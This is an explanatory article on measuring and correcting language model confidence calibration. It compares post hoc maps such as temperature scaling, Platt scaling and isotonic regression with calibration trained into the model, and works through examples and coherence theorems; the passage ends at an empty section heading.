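# Trained-in calibration versus post hoc recalibration of language model confidence

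## What is calibrated confidence, and where can it be corrected?

A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, and choosing one. It nearly always gives some answer to a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to read as fluently as its right ones, so users need an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. The model's confidence is that estimate. It is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right.

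Language models' confidence often fails this test, usually by being too high. In post hoc recalibration, an analyst leaves the model unchanged and corrects its numbers afterwards. Developers can instead build in calibration by training the model further until its own confidence needs no correction. Comparing these remedies requires a measure of how good a set of confidences is, and the common measures reward different things.

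### One hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It answers 60 of them with 90% confidence and gets 42 right. It answers the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right. The model is calibrated at the 60% level, since 24 out of 40 is 60%, but overconfident at the 90% level, where it is right only 70% of the time.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses this into one number. The analyst sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers:

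$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here that gives 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The figure depends on how the analyst groups the answers. If half the answers had 61% confidence and were right 51% of the time, and the other half had 69% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a single group covering 60% to 70% confidence would show no error.

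ECE has a worse defect, which comes from the idea of calibration itself. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) defines predictions as calibrated on a set of events when they add up to the number of events that occur. The 100 confidences above add up to 78, but only 66 answers are right. A forecaster who knows only that this model gets 66% of such questions right, and reports 66% for every answer, would have an ECE of zero. As Höltgen points out, this sort of calibration tells you how many events will occur but not which ones, so the forecaster's reports don't help anyone decide which answers to double-check.

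The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of scale. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The example has 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 672 of them and ties in 1,140, so AUROC is (672 + 570) / 2,244, or 0.55, which is only slightly better than chance.

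The Brier score responds to both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the forecaster reports *r*, the expected cost is

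$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = p(1-p) + (r-p)^2,$$

and this is smallest when *r* equals *p*. In the 90% group, where *p* is 0.7, reporting 90% costs 0.25 per answer on average and reporting 70% costs 0.21. No other report does better. Brier himself remarked that forecasters could not game the score, according to *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field.

An appendix to *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) splits the score into two parts. One is the squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, averaged over the answers. The other, called refinement, is the average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy), which shrinks as the answers in each group become nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For the 100 answers, the two parts are 0.024 and 0.222, which add up to 0.246.

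| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as the model gave it | 0.12 | 0.246 | 0.55 |
| 70% and 60%, after correction | 0 | 0.222 | 0.55 |
| 66% for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |

The constant forecaster gets a better Brier score than the uncorrected model, even though the model's confidence is slightly more informative. Lowering the model's 90% confidence to 70% removes the calibration error but does not change AUROC, because the answers keep the same ranking. Improving on the Brier score of 0.222 would require better information about individual answers.

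Even a very capable model can be badly calibrated and still discriminate usefully between problems it will solve and problems it won't. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, and put a probability on each. Of the 87 that survived an audit, the model solved nine, or 10%, against an average stated chance of 62%. ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 that a flat 50% on every problem would have scored. But AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. With only nine successes these figures are rough, but the ranking would have helped a mathematician with a limited computing budget choose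 which problems to try, even though the probabilities were much too high.

### Three signals

So far "confidence" has meant whatever number comes attached to an answer. Researchers obtain that number from a language model in three main ways.

The most direct measure of a model's confidence is the token probability, which is the probability the model assigned to the text of its answer as it wrote it. When the answer runs to several tokens, their probabilities have to be combined, often with a geometric mean so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 then give 0.71, where plain multiplication would give 0.36. A deeper problem is that the model splits its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". A low token probability may therefore reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather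 than the fact.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) offer a way around this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model first proposes an answer. The researchers then show it the question and that answer in a new prompt and ask whether the answer is true or false. They call the probability that the model assigns to "True" P(True). For their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, this probability was well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples, and less so without them. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged the proposed answer also helped.

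The remaining signal is stated confidence, which the model writes as a number or a phrase. Reading it requires no access to the model's internals, which matters because many companies do not expose token probabilities.

These signals can disagree badly. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than average token probability on the same questions. The size of the gap, and even which signal is better, also depends on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) isolated this effect by keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its grade fixed, and changing only the text that preceded the answer when the token probability was read. The study covered 20 settings, pairing five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with four question sets. The average token score was 0.149 when the answers followed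 a bare question, and 0.732 when the same answers followed the prompt that had originally asked for a best guess and a probability.

AUROC for the token score rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while AUROC for stated confidence stayed at 0.702. Rescaling alone would not have changed AUROC, so the prompt changed how the token score ranked answers. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20 settings when measured by ECE, and also in 8 when measured by AUROC. Most of the effect came from the wording of the instruction, and it also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters.

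Stated confidence depends partly on how an answer is worded. When Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form, the models gave it 11 points more confidence than an equally correct alternative name. They gave a correct answer only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong one. A result about "the model's confidence" therefore describes one signal under one prompt, and a correction fitted under one prompt may fail under another, as Kim and Kang found for token scores.

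### How well calibrated are current models?

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, fixed their analysis plan before testing 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their preferred answer and were right 79% of the time.

That average doesn't show that the errors go in both directions. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, but its stated confidence was 86%. On reading questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam, it was right 93% of the time, with a stated confidence of 79%. Psychologists have long known that people also tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

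Those two tests differ in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the actual probability. On average, the models stated 34% for the one-year margin, where the true figure was 10%, and 81% for the 20-year margin, where it was 92%.

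Confidence moved in the right direction, but not far enough, so subtracting nine points from every confidence report would make average confidence match average accuracy overall but worsen the errors on the easy tests.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150 for the others. Some of that advantage may come from memory, since about 71% of the answers from two of the five reasoning models showed strong signs that the model had drawn on the life tables. The hard-easy effect persisted when Michael and colleagues kept only answers without such signs.

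Newer models vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both reached a Brier score of 0.103, while five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence. Brier scores mix discrimination with calibration, so they don't rank the models on calibration alone. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public leaderboard for 2,500 very hard questions, reports calibration error separately, using a measure related to ECE that gives large gaps more weight. The most accurate entry gets 54.8% of questions right with a calibration error of 39 points, and the runner-up gets 46.5% with an error of 20 points.

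Task difficulty still seems to affect calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence on an easy chart-reading quiz averaged 98%, and its accuracy was 97%, but the same model family overestimated its accuracy sixfold on open conjectures.

### Three places for a correction

Return to the 60 answers that the model gave at 90% and got right 70% of the time. One can intervene at three points.

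An external map is a function, fitted after training, that converts the model's confidence into a corrected number. In the example, it would turn 90% into 70% and leave 60% unchanged. The model itself does not change and still writes "90%". Kadavath and colleagues gave an early demonstration with models trained on human preferences, whose probabilities looked miscalibrated. Adjusting the temperature, a single number that sharpens or flattens all the probabilities together, made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

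A separate confidence predictor is a second trained component that estimates from the model's text or internal states whether an answer is right. It can use information that the original confidence left out, so it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. Such information seems to exist, since *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models have a well-calibrated internal signal of their own accuracy, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of this kind, a classification head on top of the language model that estimated, from the question alone, the chance that the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia, it could still distinguish mathematics and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but its probabilities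 on those subjects were poorly calibrated.

Finally, confidence can be corrected in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers can train the model on examples of well-calibrated confidence, or reward it for confidence that turns out to be accurate, until it writes "70%" where it used to write "90%" and no later correction is needed.

On the 100 answers in the example, a perfect external map and perfect training would produce the same numbers and the same ECE of zero. Their results may differ when the questions change. Suppose the model is used on a harder subject, where answers it would have given at 90% before any correction are right only half the time. The map still converts 90% to 70%. A trained model might lower its confidence to 50% on the harder questions, or it might have learned only to write lower numbers than before, in which case it does no better than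 the map. Experiments are needed to determine which approach holds up better under such a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit a method and the data on which people use it.

Correcting a confidence number also raises the question of whose confidence it expresses. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a speaker who strongly believes that she is alive and is less confident that her next talk will go well. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, define credences as mental states corresponding to degrees of confidence in propositions. They think it plausible that language models have credences, but they consider the evidence inconclusive and doubt that current experiments measure them reliably. When an analyst's map turns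 "90%" into 70%, the 70% looks like the analyst's estimate of how reliable the model is. When the model has learned to write "70%" itself, the number could be the model's own credence. The ownership question is whether training makes it one.

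## What can an external map correct, and what can it not?

The simplest external map uses only the confidence that the model gave, not the question, the answer or the model's internal states. This makes it easy to fit, and a good one can remove most of a model's calibration error. But it can't distinguish between answers to which the model gave the same confidence, and it can produce contradictory confidences when applied to more than one kind of statement.

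### Three maps and how to fit them

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both work on log-odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds, or logit, is the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logit, or log-odds, of a probability is zero at 50%, positive above 50% and negative below it. In the running example of 100 answers, the logit of 90% is 2.20 and that of 60% is 0.41. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns log-odds back into a probability.

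Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive number *T*, the temperature:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{logit}(c)}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 moves every confidence towards 50%, and one below 1 moves every confidence away from it. In the example, a temperature of about 2.6 correctly lowers 90% to 70%, but it also lowers 60%, which was already right, to 54%.

When a model spreads its probability over several options, temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

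$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

With two options, the two formulas agree. Chatbot users may know temperature as the setting that makes text more or less random. That setting uses the same formula, but a person chooses its *T* by taste, whereas an analyst calibrating a model fits *T* to answers already known to be right or wrong.

Analysts usually fit the temperature by minimizing the average log loss, which is −ln *ĉ* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *ĉ*) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. On the 100 answers the best temperature is about 2.5, which lowers the 90% group to 71% and the other group to 54%. No single temperature fits both groups, so the fit favours the 90% group, which is larger and whose log-odds move more when *T* changes.

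Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss is a convex function of 1/*T*, so a simple optimizer finds the minimum. They also warn that if the model's top option was right on every question in the fitting data, the loss keeps falling as the temperature goes to zero, and the resulting map expresses complete certainty. A perfect record on a small data set may be luck, so a simple precaution is to forbid temperatures below 1. Mattei and Loureiro trace temperature scaling to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test whether a forecaster's probabilities varied too much or too little.

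Platt scaling adds an intercept:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\bigl(a \cdot \text{logit}(c) + b\bigr)$$

The analyst fits the slope *a* and intercept *b* together, again by minimizing the log loss. The intercept lets the map move all confidences up or down, whereas temperature scaling can only move them away from or toward 50%. With a slope of 0.247 and an intercept of 0.306, Platt scaling lowers a confidence of 90% to 70% and leaves one of 60% unchanged.

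Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. Among all functions that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the fitting data,

$$\min_{f \text{ non-decreasing}} \; \sum_i \bigl(f(c_i) - y_i\bigr)^2,$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The result is a staircase. If a more confident group of answers turns out to be less accurate than a less confident one, the fit merges them and gives both their joint accuracy. In the example the more confident group is also the more accurate, so each group simply gets its own accuracy.

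| Map | 90% becomes | 60% becomes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Temperature of 2.6 | 70% | 54% | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Platt scaling | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Isotonic regression | 70% | 60% | 0 | 0.55 |

The example favors the more flexible maps because it has only two confidence levels and the table scores each map on the answers used to fit it. Flexibility can worsen calibration on new answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made temperature scaling popular, compared several maps on image and document classifiers. One network that sorted images into 100 categories had an ECE of 16.5%. Temperature scaling reduced it to 1.3% and isotonic regression to 5.0%. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a full matrix of weights, raised it to 25.5%. The researchers had 5,000 images to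 fit its more than 10,000 parameters.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution. That is a strong assumption for language models. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted on one data set often fails on another.

### Why discrimination stays the same

AUROC was 0.55 in every row of the table, and no choice of temperature could have changed it. AUROC depends only on how the confidence of each right answer compares with that of each wrong one. A strictly increasing map *g* preserves these comparisons, because *g*(*x*) is greater than *g*(*y*) exactly when *x* is greater than *y*, and equal inputs give equal outputs. Each pair therefore contributes the same amount to AUROC as before. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and adds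 that the Brier score, which depends on the confidence values themselves, can still go up or down.

Temperature scaling of a single confidence is strictly increasing at every temperature, and Platt scaling is strictly increasing whenever its slope is positive.

The limit has a more basic source than the ranking. Any function of the confidence must give the same output to all answers with the same confidence. If the 60 answers at 90% consist of 30 on geography, all of them right, and 30 on sport, of which 12 are right, the best single output is 70%, with a Brier score of 0.21. Someone who knew each question's subject could report 100% for geography and 40% for sport, and would score 0.12. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) calls this shortfall a grouping loss, and proves that recalibration can reduce only the other avoidable part of the score, the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.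 *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) identifies a further loss that a non-decreasing map can add when it merges confidence levels that differ in accuracy.

Measurements agree with the algebra. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to the probabilities that seven models reported. This cut calibration error by a factor of 5 to 11 for the four models without extra training and by a factor of 1.3 to 3.1 for the three with it. AUROC changed by 0.003 in one model and by less than 0.001 in the others. A single map could not have changed AUROC, but the researchers fitted separate maps for each domain and on different parts of the data, so answers corrected by different maps could change order.

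The limit matters most in selective prediction, where a system answers only if its confidence passes a threshold and leaves the rest to a person. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, using MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. Their model had 7 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They wanted 75% accuracy on the answers the system kept, but even the answers the model gave with 100% confidence were right only 66.6% of the time.

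Luo and colleagues then fitted a temperature to the stated confidences and got about 47.9. At that temperature, 90% becomes 51%, and the range of confidences the model used shrinks from 50–100% to 50–62%. The new confidences were much closer to the model's accuracy, which was below 60%. But the strictest possible threshold, now 62% instead of 100%, kept the same answers, of which 66.6% were still right, and no threshold reached the target.

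Shen (2026) compared all three maps on a larger scale in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*. The study used 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and TruthfulQA includes wrong options that reflect common misconceptions. For each of the 22 model-test pairs, Shen fitted the maps to the model's stated confidence on 200 questions and evaluated them on the remaining questions.

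Platt scaling lowered ECE in 21 of the 22 pairs, often by a lot. The exception was the pair that was already the best calibrated. AUROC, which these maps could not improve, ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. Gemma 3 12B answered 89% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.51, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying the questions it got wrong.

Temperature scaling did worse because, as Shen proves, it cannot lower a confidence from above 50% to below it. A confidence above 50% has positive log-odds, which stay positive when divided by any temperature. A model that always reports more than 50% but is right less than half the time therefore remains overconfident at every temperature, with an ECE of at least 50% minus its accuracy. In eight of the 22 pairs, the fitted temperature reached Shen's maximum of 100, and the remaining ECE was within about 0.03 of this lower bound.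 Qwen2.5 0.5B, for instance, got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, so temperature scaling could not reduce its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature left an ECE of 0.283. Platt scaling, whose intercept can move confidence below 50%, reduced it to 0.060.

Shen also looked for thresholds that would keep the error rate among the retained answers below 20%, with 95% statistical confidence, and found one for only three of the 22 pairs. Qwen2.5 3B had an ECE of 0.015 on the science questions after Platt scaling, but no threshold qualified because the model was right 75% of the time and its confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones. At a limit of 10% errors no pair qualified, partly because 200 questions are too few to certify such a low rate. These are small models, and stronger ones may discriminate better. Any such improvement would come from more informative original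 confidence, since the argument about rankings holds for models of any size.

The correction is still useful. Suppose someone wants to double-check every answer that has less than an 80% chance of being right. Using the original confidences in the running example, they would check the 40 answers at 60% and trust the 60 answers at 90%, of which 18 are wrong. After Platt scaling, they would check all 100. The order of the answers is the same, but thresholds now correspond to the actual chance of being right, so people can set them from the error rate they can tolerate.

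### Maps that change the ranking

The argument about rankings applies only to strictly increasing maps of a single number. Isotonic regression fits a map that never decreases but can have flat stretches, which create ties. In Shen's study, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3. It sometimes left only one level, so confidence could not be used to choose some answers over others.

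Ties can move AUROC in either direction. If 30 of the 40 answers at 60% in the running example were right, the less confident group would be more accurate, and AUROC would be 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Isotonic regression would merge the groups, giving every answer 72% and raising AUROC to 0.5. On new questions, the same merging may discard a real difference between the groups.

Some confidence signals can be calibrated only by a map that decreases in places. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) examined models that choose which software function to call, and plotted their accuracy against their P(True) scores. Accuracy rose to about 75% at a confidence of 0.2, fell to about 63% at 0.5, climbed to nearly 90% at 0.8 and then declined again. No non-decreasing map can calibrate that signal. Histogram binning can, because it sorts answers into bins by confidence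 and gives each bin its observed accuracy, even if that is lower than the accuracy of the bin before. This reorders the answers, so the output is in effect a new confidence signal. An analyst who uses histogram binning assumes that the dips are real and not noise in the fitting data.

Temperature scaling over several options is a less obvious exception. It can change which of two questions has the more confident top answer. It never changes the top answer to a given question, because raising probabilities to the same positive power preserves their order. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other map that is linear in the model's logits or log-probabilities preserves the top answer for every possible input.

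Raising the temperature can change which of two questions has the more confident top answer. For example, a model might assign probabilities of (0.52, 0.16, 0.16, 0.16) to the options on one question and (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) on another. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling. The square root of 0.52 is 0.72 and the square root of 0.16 is 0.4, so the top answer to the first question falls to 0.72 / (0.72 + 1.2), or 0.38, while the top answer to the second stays at 0.5. This happens because a high temperature raises small probabilities relative to large ones, and three small alternatives together gain more than a single large one.

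This can't happen with two options, because the top probability then depends only on the gap between the two logits. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a similar example with three options and concludes that the effect could improve selective prediction in principle but involves very few inputs. The effect doesn't arise when an analyst fits a temperature to one stated confidence per answer, as Luo and colleagues and Shen did.

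### Can one curve correct every probability?

So far each map has corrected only the probability that the model's answer is right. The same curve can't be applied consistently to every statement, so that one reads 70% whenever the model gives 90%. Kadane and Fischhoff (2013) proved this in *A cautionary note on global recalibration*. They were writing about people, but the proof applies to any source of probabilities.

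Consistency here, which statisticians call coherence, means following the laws of probability. If exactly one of several possibilities must happen, their probabilities add up to 1. The probability that one of a smaller group of them happens is the sum of the probabilities in that group.

The maps fitted above break the laws of probability even in simple cases. A model that gives its answer a 90% chance of being right should give it a 10% chance of being wrong. The Platt map from the example turns 90% into 70% but 10% into 44%, for a total of 114%. Someone who treated both numbers as fair prices would pay $1.14 for a pair of bets that always returns exactly $1. Temperature scaling keeps the total at 100% here, turning 90% and 10% into 70% and 30%, but it fails when there are three possibilities. If each has a probability of one third, applying a temperature of 2.6 to each number separately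 gives 43% for each, or 130% in all.

Kadane and Fischhoff show that every curve except the identity, which changes nothing, must fail somewhere. Let *f* be the curve, and take *n* equally likely possibilities, exactly one of which will happen. Before correction each has probability 1/*n*, and after correction each has probability *f*(1/*n*). The corrected probabilities must also add up to 1, so

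$$n \cdot f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right) = 1, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \tfrac{1}{n}.$$

Now consider the event that one of the first *k* possibilities happens. Its original probability is *k*/*n*, so its corrected probability is *f*(*k*/*n*). By the laws of probability this must equal the sum of the corrected probabilities of its parts:

$$f\!\left(\tfrac{k}{n}\right) = k \cdot f\!\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\right) = \tfrac{k}{n}.$$

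The curve therefore leaves every fraction between 0 and 1 unchanged. Because it never decreases, it must also leave every number between those fractions unchanged.

One of the proof's four assumptions is that there are enough equally likely possibilities. Kadane and Fischhoff consider this harmless because anyone who assigns a continuous distribution to a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, can divide its range into as many equally likely intervals as the proof requires. They consider it equally harmless to assume that the corrected numbers are coherent, since these are meant to be frequencies and frequencies obey the laws of probability.

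Another assumption is that the correction depends only on the stated number. This fails if the analyst also knows which event the number refers to. Suppose a weather forecaster overestimates the chance of rain. An analyst can coherently lower an 80% chance of rain to 70% and raise the matching 20% chance of a dry day to 30%. But the analyst can't lower every 80%, because the same bias suggests raising an 80% chance of a dry day.

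The remaining assumption is that the original numbers are coherent, and Kadane and Fischhoff doubt that people's are. Psychologists have found that the numbers people report depend on the response scale, the range of answers they expect to use and how hard they expect the questions to be. If the numbers were never probabilities, the theorem doesn't rule out translating them into probabilities. But because the numbers vary with these conditions, there is no single right correction for each one. A curve fitted on hard questions, where people are overconfident, would lower their confidence on easy ones, where it should be raised. Kadane and Fischhoff recommend giving people prompt, clear feedback so that they report better probabilities to begin with.

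They credit several authors with earlier versions of their result, including Seidenfeld (1985) in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*. Seidenfeld concluded that surveys designed to produce a recalibration curve are useless unless they take account of how the questions are connected. The proof shows why. The contradictions appear only among logically linked events, and treating the survey answers as separate numbers hides those links. Seidenfeld also warned that scoring people on calibration over a short run rewards them for hedging. They can report the frequency for a broad class of cases instead of their opinion of the case at hand, as the forecaster who reports 66% for all 100 answers does.

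### Can a forecaster correct itself?

An older theorem, from *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982), concerns forecasters who want to recalibrate their own probabilities. It considers someone who gives a probability of rain every day, knows all the earlier outcomes, and derives every forecast from one coherent set of beliefs. Any rule may select which days to check, provided it uses only what the forecaster knew beforehand. For example, it could select all the days with a forecast close to 30%. Dawid proved that if the rule selects infinitely many days, the forecaster must be certain of being calibrated on them in the long run, giving probability 1 to the gap between the average forecast and the share of rainy days shrinking to zero.

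The reason is that a coherent forecaster expects no error in any particular direction. Number the chosen days 1, 2, 3 and so on, let *Y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p* be the forecast. Given everything known the day before, the expected value of *Y* − *p* is zero by the forecaster's own lights. Dawid adds up the errors, dividing each by the number of the day:

$$U_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{Y_i - p_i}{i}$$

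The variance of each term is at most 1/(4*i*²), so the variance of the sum never exceeds π²/24, or about 0.41. Such a sum converges to a finite limit with probability 1, and Kronecker's lemma then implies that the average of the errors goes to zero.

Suppose it rained on only 60% of the days for which a forecaster said 80%. The forecaster can't coherently correct today's 80% to 60%, because they already knew about that record when they arrived at 80%, and they can't give the same event two different probabilities on the same information. Dawid concludes that recalibrating one's own sequential forecasts is incoherent. He takes this as a reason to doubt that coherence is always the right standard, because it requires forecasters to rule out their own miscalibration, which is common.

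Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, found the theorem less troubling. Coherence requires only that beliefs fit together, and someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no others is perfectly coherent. Dawid had left open whether someone with coherent beliefs could take their own forecasting record into account so well that they could never turn out miscalibrated. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that this is impossible.

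Dawid writes that the dilemma is harmless if the forecaster is a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis. Its users never regarded it as infallible, and they adjust or discard it when its predictions go wrong. An analyst who fits a map to a language model is in the same position as those users. If the model gives 90%, the analyst may believe 70% based on the record of past answers at 90%, so nobody holds two probabilities at once. But this defence works only because the 70% is the analyst's probability, which is less clear once someone builds the fitted temperature into the model's weights.

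### What the theorem means for language models

Language models' confidence scores are often incoherent before recalibration. The models that Kim and Kang tested, for example, gave different confidence to two names for the same correct answer. Kadane and Fischhoff's theorem therefore doesn't strictly rule out a general recalibration curve for such models. But their warning about people still applies to models, because the prompt and the difficulty of the task affect both a model's confidence and the correction it needs.

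Most external maps avoid the theorem more simply, by applying to only one statement per question, "my answer is right". The proof requires a curve that applies to every event, including the parts and combinations of other events. An analyst who turns 90% into 70% can set the probability that the answer is wrong to 30% by subtraction, without running 10% through the map.

Recalibration can still make confidences incoherent, because statements of this form can also be logically related. Suppose a model has three candidate answers to one question, only one of which can be right, and gives them P(True) scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These scores are coherent, but applying temperature scaling to each separately, at a temperature of 2, gives 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25, which add up to 1.20. The same could happen with separate questions whose answers exclude one another. An analyst who uses only the confidence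 in the model's final answer will seldom encounter this problem, but a system that compares corrected confidences across candidates can.

Temperature scaling over a list of options solves this by rescaling the results to add up to 1. Guo and colleagues describe a similar repair for isotonic regression, in which each option is mapped separately and then divided by the total, although this can change which option ranks first. The theorem does not apply after rescaling because each corrected probability depends on the whole list of probabilities rather than on one alone. It therefore also depends on how the analyst draws up the list.

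Applying a temperature of 2 to the earlier probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) together means taking their square roots, which are 0.775, 0.548 and 0.316, and rescaling them to sum to 1. The first answer then has a probability of 0.47. If the other two answers are first merged into "something else", with a probability of 0.4, the same temperature gives the first answer 0.55. The original probabilities were coherent, and so is each corrected list on its own, but the two lists give the same answer different probabilities. Only a temperature of 1 avoids this in general, because the sum of two powers equals the power of the sum for all probabilities only when the power is 1.

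The effect of temperature scaling can depend on whether equivalent answers are merged before or after it is applied. This goes unnoticed with fixed multiple-choice options, because the list is always the same, but it is more serious when a model answers freely and can word one answer in several ways. Suppose the model gives "Washington" 0.3, "George Washington" 0.3 and "Adams" 0.4, so the probability that the answer is Washington is 0.6. A temperature of 2, meant to reduce overconfidence, lowers this to 0.55 if the analyst merges the two names first, but raises it to 0.63 if the analyst merges them afterwards.

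Longer answers complicate temperature scaling because, in practice, the temperature acts on each next-token distribution separately. Mattei and Loureiro show that this differs from applying it to the probabilities of whole answers. They construct a model that writes two tokens, where the first is nearly a coin toss. The slightly likelier choice leads to another near coin toss, and the other leads to a second token that is almost certain. Over part of the temperature range, *lowering* the temperature makes the whole text less predictable, because the model more often picks the first token that leaves the second uncertain. Scaling the probabilities of whole answers would always make the text more predictable as the temperature fell, but it requires a sum over every possible text, and there are far too many to compute.

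## How can a model learn calibrated confidence from examples?

Post hoc recalibration uses an external map to correct a model's confidence after training, but training itself can also produce calibrated confidence. In pretraining, the first phase, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. This calibrates some of the model's confidence signals, although nobody designed it to. It does much less for stated confidence, which developers have to train separately.

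### Why predicting text rewards calibration

At each token, the model incurs a log loss of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that after a certain stretch of text, token *i* comes next with frequency *p*ᵢ and the model gives it probability *q*ᵢ. The average loss is then

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

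The first term on the right depends only on the text. The second is zero when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies and positive otherwise, so the model does best by matching them.

No real model reaches that optimum, but calibration requires much less. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a simple test. Take a set *A* of possible texts. The model gives the set a total probability of *q*(*A*), and its true frequency is *p*(*A*). Now multiply the model's probability for every text in *A* by a factor *s*, and rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. At *s* = 1, where nothing has changed yet, the slope of the average loss is

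$$\frac{dL}{ds}\bigg|_{s=1} = q(A) - p(A).$$

If the model gives the set too much probability, the slope is positive, so a slightly smaller *s* lowers the loss. Adjusting a single number would therefore improve a model that is miscalibrated in this way, and a long training run has probably made such an improvement already.

Calibration doesn't make a model accurate. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model, which has had only pretraining, can be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

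### From tokens to meanings

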